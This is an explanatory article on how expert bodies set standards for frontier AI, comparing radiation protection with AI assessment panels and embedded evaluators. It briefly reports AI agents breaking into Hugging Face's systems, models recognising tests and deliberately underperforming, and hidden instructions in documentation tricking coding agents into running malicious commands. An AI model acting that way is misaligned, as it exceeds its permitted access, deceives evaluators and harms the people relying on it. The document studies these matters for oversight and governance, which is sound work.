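# Expert-consensus bodies and the setting of standards for frontier AI

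## What expert-consensus bodies are and why frontier AI has come to rely on them

An expert-consensus body is a group chosen for its knowledge that issues findings or recommendations in its collective name. Each body's decision rule defines how much agreement counts as consensus, which may be less than unanimity. Such bodies have advised for decades on how much radiation hospital workers may receive, what destroys the ozone layer and how much solvent vapour is tolerable in a factory. More recently, they have formed to address frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies, known as developers, train these models. In much of the world, no regulator has told them how to test a model, which results should make them stop or which outsiders should be allowed to examine it.

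On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would work as embedded evaluators, with continuing access to some of its internal systems, records or staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Safety researchers immediately objected that the access was too narrow. OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, according to NPR's paraphrase in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

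The reply was convenient for OpenAI, but it was not far wrong. The existing rules came from two interested parties, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a prospective assessor, and nobody with authority over both had written any. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, including time to fix problems before publication. Eight days later, Apollo published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which it offered as a minimal starting point and hoped others would adopt.

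### Findings, recommendations and requirements

A standard is a documented requirement or method, specific enough that someone can check whether it was followed. Formal standards organisations use the word more narrowly. Two of the largest, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), reserve it for documents that are based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. Roberts and Ziosi adopt that definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. They reject a wider one by the political scientists Büthe and Mattli, which also covers rules from business consortia and other informal groups, because it includes too many kinds of document to analyse together. That objection is fair, but the narrow definition leaves out much of the guidance available to frontier AI developers,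 so whether compliance can be checked is a more useful test, whoever issued the document.

Scientific assessments and safety frameworks are often mistaken for standards. A scientific assessment reports what the evidence shows but does not set requirements. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a stated threshold. A framework may contain requirements that an outsider could check, but the developer wrote them and can usually change them.

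In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside tests could not have caught this. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that the developer is about to release, and the trouble had arisen much earlier in development. The finding is that models can do serious harm before anyone outside has tested them. People with the training records could disprove it if it is false, but it obliges nobody to do anything.

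Apollo's recommendation was that developers should admit embedded evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's. This does not follow from the finding alone. One has to add that catching such failures from outside is worth the cost in secrecy and staff time, and that independent evaluators are the right people for the job. Someone could accept every word of the finding and still prefer government inspectors, or earlier testing by the developer's own staff. (Apollo also stood to gain from its own advice, which is no reason to reject it but is a reason to want the argument checked by someone else.)

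A requirement has to specify who does what, by when, and what record proves it. A hypothetical one might state that, within five working days of putting any checkpoint to internal use, the developer must give the evaluator the same access to it that its own safety staff have, and must log every request it refuses, with the reason. An auditor could use the log to check whether the company had complied, but could not do so if the requirement were only for "employee-equivalent access".

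The vagueness has already led to a dispute. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". In November Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described the same programme as "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both may be right. Employees of the same company can have very different levels of access, and no document specifies which level Altman meant, so the dispute over whether he kept his promise can't be settled.

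Evidence doesn't supply the missing numbers either. The Hugging Face incident doesn't show whether an evaluator needs access within five days or fifty. Someone has to choose a deadline, and experts who agree on the finding may well disagree about what it should be.

### Authority that rests on knowledge

Why would a government or a company listen to a group that cannot give it orders? Political scientists have a standard account of this. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, described what he called epistemic communities. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy in that field. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they have four things in common:

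- shared normative beliefs, which give them a value-based reason to act;
- shared causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, and so about which policies would lead to which outcomes;
- shared notions of validity, meaning criteria of their own for weighing and accepting knowledge;
- a common policy enterprise, which is to say a set of practices that they direct at a set of problems, presumably because they believe that people will be better off for it.

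Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from other groups by their combination of shared commitments and shared causal beliefs. In his scheme, economists as a whole are a profession because they share methods but not commitments, while Keynesians might count as an epistemic community. Interest groups have commitments but lack the shared causal beliefs. Haas proposed a test to tell the two apart. If anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the regulation of whaling, he classed the scientists who study whales as an epistemic community, and both the whaling industry's managers and the environmental lobby as interest groups. The test is demanding, and it is hard to apply to a group whose beliefs nobody has yet refuted.

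According to Haas, the members' claims to knowledge, backed by their tests of validity, are their main source of power. Policymakers listen because they think the experts know. They still choose the policy, although experts can shape that choice by showing which options will not work. A regulator has legal authority, so its rules bind even a company that thinks they are foolish, and a court can punish the company for breaking them. An expert body has to persuade, and it can lose influence if its members prove wrong or appear to have been bought. Its advantage over a regulator is that its influence need not stop at a border. Haas thought that a community with members in many countries would have a much more sustained influence than a national one.

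Haas acknowledged that leaders sometimes ask for advice to justify what they already want to do, and that they can blame the experts if it goes badly. He also drew two lessons from John Ikenberry's study, in the same special issue, of the economic settlement after the Second World War: experts could agree only on matters removed from political disputes, and the distribution of power among states still strongly affected how far states followed them. The first condition is hard to meet for frontier AI, which is politically contested.

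Haas also thought that decision makers often do not notice how little they understand, and that it may take a crisis to overcome habit and send them to the experts. The events of 2026 fit this well, with the breach in the summer, the promises in September and the evaluators' admission in November. They fit less well in that Haas was writing about states, while here a company asked the experts and set the terms.

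It is also doubtful that experts on frontier AI form one epistemic community. Apollo Research concentrates on loss of control through scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by a committee of mostly Chinese but also European and other experts, names misuse and crime, the integrity of information and the failure of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It judges that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks remain insufficiently understood. Both groups want dangerous capabilities tested before deployment, but they seem to share values and a policy enterprise more than causal beliefs. Two documents are thin evidence for a whole field, but they are reason enough to be wary of claims that the experts agree.

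The theory of epistemic communities offers limited help in understanding the people now writing rules for frontier AI, who include company engineers, staff of small non-profit organisations and civil servants. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that the idea had not evolved much beyond the 1992 volume and that most research had narrowed it to groups of scientists, although Haas had not required this.

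### Where the law already applies

Some places have binding rules. In the European Union, the AI Act has placed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with heavier duties for the most capable models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Independent experts drafted the code of practice that developers can use to show compliance. In California, a statute in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The state also sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The US federal government has relied on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,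 a voluntary agreement that OpenAI cited as one reason for admitting its assessors.

Arrangements elsewhere are uneven. The World Internet Conference's experts examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The review may have missed unpublished arrangements, and it could not show how well any arrangements work.

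Even the binding laws leave out the technical detail. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but experts still have to write those protocols. California's statute requires developers to explain how their frameworks take account of national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, so it depends on such standards and practices existing. A legislature can pass a duty like these in a year and leave experts to work out its content over a much longer period.

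### The bodies that have taken up the work

Roberts and Ziosi asked 50 specialists in AI standards whether the formal standards organisations could supply that content. The interviewees credited the international organisations with strong reputations and robust procedures, but doubted that these bodies could keep up with the speed and complexity of the technology. Their study examined fairness in language models. The difficulty is probably worse for dangerous capabilities, a newer subject with fewer settled methods. Meanwhile, industry consortia and government AI safety institutes have been issuing guidance, benchmarks and technical reports that often serve the same purpose as a formal standard, so very different kinds of bodies now publish documents that look much alike.

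| Kind of body | Example | What it produces | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental panel | The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Scientific assessments | None; governments may ignore the findings |
| Regulator's panel | The scientific panel of independent experts under the EU's AI Act | Advice and alerts to the Commission's AI Office | None of its own; the regulator may act on an alert |
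| Network of government institutes | The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Joint tests and shared methods of evaluation | None |
| Formal standards organisation | ISO and IEC, through their joint technical committee | Standards adopted by vote, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
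| Evaluators' association | The AI Evaluator Forum | Shared conditions for outside evaluations | None |
| Developers' association | The Frontier Model Forum | Technical reports and guidance on safety practice | None |

The fourth row shows the main route from expertise to law. A legislature can turn a voluntary standard into an obligation by referring to it, without writing the technical part itself. In the EU, for instance, a company that follows the relevant standards of the European organisations CEN and CENELEC will be presumed to comply with the AI Act.

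Without such a reference, these bodies can publish, persuade and embarrass, but they cannot order a developer to do anything. It is unclear whether those powers are enough to set a standard that a reluctant company will follow when no regulator backs the experts. Frontier AI adds a difficulty that Haas did not have to consider, since the experts he described generally knew more than the officials who consulted them. At OpenAI, the people granting access know more about the models than the people they admit, and they decide what the visitors may see. It is also unclear whether experts can write sound standards when developers hold most of the knowledge needed to write them.

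## How radiation experts set worldwide limits without legal authority

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) has never had the power to enforce its recommendations, but most countries take their legal limits on radiation exposure from them. An international congress of radiologists founded it in Stockholm in 1928, when X-rays and radium were injuring and killing the hospital staff who worked with them. The ICRP reports in *Governance* that it is now a charity registered in England and Wales, that about 350 experts from around 40 countries contribute to its work, and that legislation in most countries closely follows its recommendations. In 1995, a US federal appeals court similarly called the recommendations a "primary basis" for federal regulation of the nuclear industry.

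### From medical records to national law

Limits on radiation dose start with studies of people who survived the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *The dual vulnerability of transnational, science-based standards in the national legal order* (Kanetake, 2017) traces how the findings make their way into national law. Shortly after the war, the United States set up a commission to study the people of the two cities. Its successor, the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, continues the work, funded by the American and Japanese governments. The main study has followed about 120,000 people since 1950, roughly 94,000 of them survivors and 27,000 unexposed. No one measured the survivors' doses at the time, so researchers estimate each person's dose from their distance to the explosion and whatever shielded them, and then compare rates of illness at different doses.

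In 1955 the UN General Assembly created the intergovernmental UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) to gather and evaluate findings of this kind. The ICRP then recommends how to act on UNSCEAR's assessments. Volunteer task groups draft the ICRP's reports under four standing committees (on effects, doses, medicine and application), and a Main Commission, whose members serve four-year terms, approves every report before publication.

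In its early decades, the ICRP looked for a threshold below which radiation did no harm. By 1965 it had accepted that even a low dose might carry some probability of causing cancer. Radiation protection now generally relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk stays proportional to dose down to zero. This assumption is very hard to check at low doses, because a small increase in cancer is hard to distinguish from the background rate. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

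Even if the model is right, it does not determine where to set the limit. The ICRP has put the cancer risk from 1 millisievert (mSv, a unit of dose weighted for biological effect) in a year at about 5 cases per 100,000 people. If risk is proportional to dose, 20 mSv means about 100 cases and 50 mSv about 250. No amount of survivor data can show whether a worker should accept a risk of one in 1,000 for a year's work, or one in 400, or neither. The ICRP says its system rests on value judgements as well as science.

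The recommendations next go to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and monitors civil nuclear technology. In March 1960 its governors stated that its basic safety standards would follow the ICRP as far as possible, and later editions have done so. Other agencies, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization, co-sponsor the standards. This must have spared the ICRP much persuading, because once a handful of international secretariats accepted its figures, a government with few radiation experts of its own could take them from an official document.

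The dose limit binds employers only through national law. The European directive of 1996 drew on the ICRP's recommendations, and the UK based its 1999 regulations on the directive. From then on, a British hospital that exceeded the limit was breaking the law, whether or not it accepted the ICRP's advice.

### One limit, from 1934 to 2026

The ICRP issued its first numerical limit in 1934. It roughly halved the figure in 1950 and later cut it again by a factor of about three, according to *History of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*, a paper in *Health Physics*. American, British and Canadian specialists had already agreed on 0.3 röntgen (the unit then in use) a week before the 1950 revision, so it was not a free exchange among the world's experts. Rolf Sievert, the Swedish physicist who had been the commission's first president, and a German colleague wanted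 0.1 but did not get it.

The later figures are easier to compare. Japan's Ministry of the Environment lists the ICRP's limits since 1977 in *International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*, and the last row gives the American limits, converted from rem.

| Source of the limit | Workers | General public |
|---|---|---|
| ICRP, 1977 | 50 mSv a year | 5 mSv a year |
| ICRP, 1990 | 100 mSv over five years, and no more than 50 in any one year | 1 mSv a year |
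| ICRP, 2007 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| US regulations, 2026 | 50 mSv a year | 1 mSv a year |

Between the events in the first two rows, a joint American and Japanese group recalculated the doses that the bomb survivors had received. The ICRP used the new system, DS86, to revise its estimates of cancer risk and eventually its limits. The correction to the data passed through every step of the chain, but it did not reach British regulations until 1999.

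The United States adopted the stricter limit for the public but not the one for workers. Kanetake cites a 2006 review, which found that every other member of the Nuclear Energy Agency, a group of mostly rich countries, had implemented the 1990 recommendations, and that the American rules did not conflict with them. The second finding seems generous, since an American nuclear worker may lawfully receive 250 mSv over five years, two and a half times what the ICRP recommends.

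Since 1977 the ICRP has held that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the limit, as the encyclopedia entry *International Commission on Radiological Protection* explains. Regulators call this principle ALARA. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to delete it. The US Department of Energy had already stopped using it, according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026).

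President Trump ordered the NRC in 2025 to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model behind it. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC kept the model in its proposal because the evidence did not support any dose as categorically safe, but rejected ALARA as too subjective. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the principle to telling motorists to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. He also cited an urgent demand for electricity, partly from AI and data centres. Critics such as Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that companies would lose their incentive to keep protecting people once doses were below the limit.

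The rule could take effect early in 2027. If it does, it will keep the scientific model, despite a presidential order, but drop the value judgement. Haas's account of expert authority would roughly predict this. A regulator that ignores the evidence on cancer looks ignorant and may lose in court, whereas one that disagrees about what is "reasonable" has only made a different value judgement.

### Serwer's explanation

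Daniel Serwer, a former American diplomat who has been thinking about the ICRP since the 1970s, asked in the notice for a talk (2024) why norms for ionising radiation are universally respected despite having no legal force. He answers in *A new book is a joy hackers are not* (2024) that an epistemic community of global experts upholds these norms, and that it has protected both the businesses that use radiation and the people exposed to it. In *Epistemic communities* (2026), he adds that such experts want to base their decisions on data but also respond to pressure from specialists among them, competing institutions and the public.

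All three pressures acted on the ICRP in the 1950s. Geneticists feared that small doses spread over whole populations would harm later generations, and they pressed for tighter limits than many radiologists thought necessary. Sievert warned his colleagues in 1952 that a second international committee might take over industrial hazards if they confined themselves to medicine. In 1954, fallout from an American bomb test struck the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat, and helped turn radiation from a medical concern into a public one. The ICRP widened its remit and tightened its limits, partly to keep its position. This part of Serwer's account is more persuasive than any appeal to the wisdom of experts, because a body that can lose its position to a rival has a reason to listen to its critics.

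Serwer says the model might extend to AI, human genome editing and neurotechnology, because each has benefits to balance against serious risks. The usual nuclear comparison for AI is with the IAEA, which governments run and which can send inspectors. An essay published by CIRSD, a policy institute in Belgrade, lists OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who have called for a similar body for AI. Serwer's model needs no treaty to begin, which is a large part of its appeal.

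One reason for caution about the ICRP example is that it depended on regulators. The ICRP's recommendations have no legal force, but the limits that employers obey do, because the ICRP persuaded governments and governments then compelled companies.

The other concerns power. Rentetzi's *The Politics of Radiation Protection* (2022) introduces a set of historical studies in which states matter much more than they do in Serwer's account. In one, Linda Richards argues that scientists working for the US Atomic Energy Commission set the agenda, and that the United States could discipline the WHO's experts because it was the WHO's main funder. Rentetzi also argues that the IAEA gradually displaced the ICRP as the leading body in the field. American power helps to explain the 1950 limit, but it explains the table above less well. If it were the only factor, other countries would presumably have kept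 the American limit for workers too, but they adopted a stricter one.

### Who receives the dose and who chooses the limit

Kanetake thinks standards like these are fragile because the science behind them is uncertain and the people who live with the consequences have little say in them. Both of her cases come from Japan and concern what a government did with the experts' work.

Japanese law pays a special allowance to bomb survivors whose illness resulted from radiation. To decide who qualified, the government relied on DS86, a system for estimating survivors' radiation doses. A woman named Ohe entered Hiroshima 13 days after the bombing, when she was 16, and spent seven days at a school 350 metres from the hypocentre, helping survivors and disposing of bodies. She drank the tap water. She later had diarrhoea and lost hair, and from her late thirties she had a series of cancers. But DS86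 dealt mainly with direct exposure at the moment of the explosion, and the official criteria put her dose at zero. The government rejected her application twice.

When survivors went to court, Japan's Supreme Court noted in 2000 that DS86 still had unknown aspects and criticised its automatic use. From 2003, another 306 plaintiffs brought collective cases in 17 district courts. In 2008 the government relented and began certifying people with certain illnesses largely according to where they had been and when. The share of registered survivors with certification rose from 0.88% before the collective cases to 4.5% in 2014. This does not show that DS86 was a poor basis for dose limits, since a model can estimate a population's average risk well enough and still be badly wrong about one person. Kanetake makes a similar point about statistics. The government was wrong to treat international endorsement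 of DS86 for one purpose as proof that it suited another.

Her other case is the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The government raised the permissible dose for the public from 1 mSv a year to 20, and initially applied the higher figure to school playgrounds. Ministers repeatedly told parliament that this was within the ICRP's recommendations, which do allow a range of 1 to 20 mSv in the aftermath of an emergency. But somebody still had to choose a limit within that range. Holding to 1 mSv would have meant evacuating far more people, which had to be weighed against the exposure of children. The ICRP had stated as early as 1959 that the final decision on risks and benefits rested with each country. By citing the experts, ministers could avoid debating that tradeoff in public.

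The lack of legal force seems less attractive because it let the recommendations avoid parliamentary approval. A treaty would have needed that approval, but officials could adopt a private body's recommendation by administrative notice.

The American anti-nuclear group NIRS, in *International Commission on Radiological Protection*, calls the ICRP a "self-appointed, pronuclear advocacy organization". The charge has some basis. The ICRP's members are elected, but governments have no representation. Its funders have included the US Department of Energy and industry groups. Its 1990 recommendations list a chairman at Argentina's atomic energy commission and a vice-chairman at a French nuclear research centre. In 1962 the ICRP defended one of its limits partly by citing the benefits it expected from the expansion of atomic energy.

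Yet under that same chairman the ICRP cut the public's limit to a fifth of its 1977 level and lowered the average dose a worker could receive. These cuts would be surprising if the nuclear industry had simply been steering the body meant to restrain it. They don't rule out a milder complaint, that people who want nuclear power to continue will choose limits that allow it to.

The ICRP has moved some way towards its critics. From 1990 it put more weight on protecting individuals and less on the total benefit to society. It began public consultation on its draft reports in 2002, and in 2007 it stated that everyone concerned with radiological protection has to make value judgements. In 2018 it published guidance on the ethics of its system, which includes prudence, justice and dignity alongside the duty to do good and avoid harm. These changes make its choices easier to see and dispute, but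 they do not give the people affected, such as parents in Fukushima, a vote. Kanetake describes the consultation as a channel for professional bodies.

### Which of the conditions hold for frontier AI

Even if Serwer is right about how the experts behaved, they also had favourable circumstances, and a similar group working on frontier AI would have few of them.

Radiologists had an agreed unit by the early 1930s, so the ICRP could recommend a single limit, and a hospital and a power station could each use an instrument to check that they met it. Frontier AI has no such unit. A score on one test of hacking ability does not convert into a score on another test, let alone into a probability of harm. Someone may yet devise a common measure, but Ohe's case is a warning that officials, once they have a number, are apt to forget what it leaves out.

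No company owned the evidence. The survivor studies belonged to a research body funded by two governments, and its results went to an international committee. The US government classified wartime research on radiation and, during the occupation of Japan, controlled what the public could read about the bombs' effects. But governments that wanted limits could release what they held. With frontier AI, the developers hold most of the evidence, so this condition is not met. That is probably the most damaging failure, because experts cannot do the first step in the chain without the data.

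AI only partly matches the ICRP's situation on expertise. The ICRP's founders came from hospitals and physics laboratories in several countries, and they were protecting themselves and their colleagues, so they had a strong reason to want limits that worked. Universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes employ people who can test an AI model, but experience of building the most capable models is much more concentrated. Unlike radiologists, the engineers who have that experience are not the people most immediately exposed to the harm.

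An AI standards body could not work at the ICRP's pace. A human body responds to a given dose of radiation today just as it did in 1934, so the ICRP could wait 13 years between its 1977 and 1990 recommendations, and Britain could take another nine to legislate. A limit written for one frontier model may barely apply to the next, which could be less than a year away. An AI body could perhaps set rules for how developers test and report, which would stay relevant for longer than rules about particular abilities.

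Governments willing to legislate are easier to find. The EU and California have already passed laws, but the US federal government has not. The radiation system spread around the world although the United States kept its own limit for workers, but that exception affected only workers in the United States. An American exception for frontier AI would exclude much of what the standard was written to cover, because many of the leading AI developers are American.

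## How international panels assess the evidence on AI

In radiation protection, UNSCEAR weighs the scientific findings and the ICRP recommends what to do about them. Frontier AI now has two bodies that do roughly UNSCEAR's job. The International AI Safety Report is a recurring assessment that governments commissioned at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to its latest edition. The UN General Assembly created the other body, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

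### The commission that researchers proposed in 2023

A few months before the Bletchley summit, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors, including Bengio, proposed a Commission on Frontier AI in the paper *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Governments would set up the commission, and experts would use it to build a consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and how to manage those risks. Possible models included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the scientists who assess ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol.

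Ho and his co-authors expected a commission to struggle with the science, because future capabilities are hard to predict and there was little research on the risks for it to summarise. They thought it might have to organise conferences and publish research agendas to get that research done. They also worried that governments would politicise it. They thought that the more subjects it took on, the less likely its experts were to agree well enough to make credible recommendations.

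*International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, separate from its proposed Commission on Frontier AI, to set international standards, help countries adopt them and possibly monitor compliance. Governments have since created two bodies that resemble the commission, but none much like the governance organisation.

### Two assessments, step by step

The first column below is based on the editions of the International AI Safety Report and its written principles and procedures. The second is based on the UN panel's *FAQ* and its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

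| Step | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Summarise research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, without policy recommendations | Summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside military use, without prescribing policy |
| Members | A chair and a writing team, with an advisory panel that more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appoints for three years |
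| Evidence | Existing research, including developers' publications | The same |
| Drafting | The writing team drafts; the chair has final responsibility | Members draft, with rapporteurs and editors from UN agencies |
| Outside review | The advisory panel, companies and civil society groups comment on drafts | None described so far; wider consultation is to follow |
| Dissent | The text describes where experts disagree | "Broad consensus"; no member has to endorse every point |
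| Publication | January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between | Preliminary report in July 2026, full report due in 2027 |

The rows on members and drafting matter most because they show who can block a sentence. In the International AI Safety Report, only the chair can. The countries' nominees advise and comment, and governments have no vote on the text. This makes the report quick to produce, but its authority rests heavily on the chair's judgement and reputation.

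An open call for members of the UN panel in the autumn of 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 candidates, with no more than two from any country.

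In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, an odd charge given that the panel cannot set rules and the Assembly had created it by consensus six months earlier. Two of the panel's 40 members are from the United States, but the vote showed that the government with the most frontier developers under its jurisdiction would not support the panel. This is roughly the politicisation that Ho and his co-authors feared.

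Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining over the UN's AI panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and they largely got their way. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. Each IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years.

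The UN panel published its report within four months of its first meeting, after a three-day plenary in Madrid and over 60 virtual meetings, and the report shows signs of haste. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the body of the report, the figure is roughly 60%, applies only to the United States, and uses 1940 as the baseline. The panel also describes a 1,000% surge in security fixes to the Firefox browser, but the rise it cites, from 20 or 30 a month to 423, is at least 1,300%. None of these errors affects a major finding, but outside review would probably have caught them.

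The breadth of the UN panel's preliminary report may have weakened it more than the speed at which it was written. It covers seven domains, including agriculture, child safety, jobs and the survival of minority languages, in fewer than 50 pages. The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI and its risks, and has far more room to explain how good the evidence is. Its 2024 interim edition also set criteria for a good source, which included engaging with the existing literature, discussing objections in good faith and being open about the limits of its methods. The UN panel's report contains no comparable criteria.

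Neither body runs experiments or can demand a company's records. Their assessments also overlap more than separate assessments should. The UN panel's two central claims about evidence are that assurance of AI safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, and that policymakers face a dilemma because it may be too late to act by the time good evidence exists. For both claims, the panel cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as first author. The claims may well be right, but their appearance in both documents does not amount to two independent confirmations.

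The two bodies also treat dissent differently. The International AI Safety Report describes a split among experts over whether people could lose control of advanced AI, with some finding the idea implausible and others taking it very seriously. The UN panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, yet its disclaimer says only that members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" ("unilateral" presumably means "unanimous" here). The disclaimer does not say how many members had to agree or how the panel handled points on which they disagreed.

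### What the UN panel found about safeguards

The panel's most useful finding for anyone writing a standard is that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluations. Apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the standardised third-party assessments that makers of drugs and aircraft face. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds, and no outsider verifies whether a model has crossed them.

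Giving outsiders access would not be enough, because the tests are unreliable even when run honestly. A model may have memorised the answers during training. Many tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and the panel warns that such a model could deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or of its own accord. The International AI Safety Report had similarly found in February that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release for this reason.

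A company that keeps its model private has the most power to prevent misuse, but the panel rates even this as "currently insufficient". A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, has almost no such power afterwards. In one study, attackers hid instructions in the documentation and code that widely used coding agents read. In the worst case, this tricked the agents into running malicious commands in 84% of attempts. The panel also finds that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking.

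The panel also cannot yet draw confident conclusions about how well rules for companies work. It found over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and reports that they rarely include measures of their own effects. Some include no measures at all, while others cover only inputs such as money spent or training courses held. The panel can therefore report that current safeguards are failing to keep pace, but it lacks the evidence to identify which rules would work better.

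In September, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI applied this analysis to the Hugging Face breach in its first thematic brief. The brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concluded that stopping the breach did not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents.

The preliminary report goes beyond assessment in places. It states that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, developers and scientists. The second statement is a mild recommendation by a UN panel for a UN role. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that much of the panel's subject was political from the start, because deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk involves assumptions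 about the role AI should play in society. He is right about the questions of investment and development that concern him most, but his objection is weaker for the findings on testing, because whether a model has memorised a test's answers does not depend on political assumptions.

### The dispute over the panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden challenged it in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the panel had given readers no way to check whether it was independent, but wrote that their findings were not evidence that the panel had been captured. Some of their criticisms are stronger than others.

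The one about interests holds up best. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund. It gives no amounts or conditions, and does not say which support was in money and which in kind. The report identifies its members only by name and country. The panel's *Panel Members* page adds short biographies with their posts, such as Bengio's as co-president of the organisation LawZero, but a biography is not a declaration of interests, and the report contains none. (The Umeå researchers disclosed that Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and named their own lab's funders, which is more than the preliminary report contains about any of its 40 authors.)

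The UN requires members of its AI panel to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and they serve in a personal capacity, according to the panel's FAQ. The FAQ does not specify who reads the disclosures or whether outsiders will see them. An early draft of the founding resolution would have required candidates to disclose their interests when nominated, a clause that the International Chamber of Commerce welcomed (ICC, 2025). Oweke points out that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not settle how the panel would make its rules of procedure.

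Expert bodies sometimes keep their members' declarations of interest private. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee that reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its declarations and set up a similar committee, with rules on when a member must step aside.

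According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. The Slovak news agency SITA, in *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN pre umelú inteligenciu*, identified one at Google DeepMind and another at Microsoft. By contrast, under the EU (2025) rules for its own scientific panel, experts should be independent of any AI provider.

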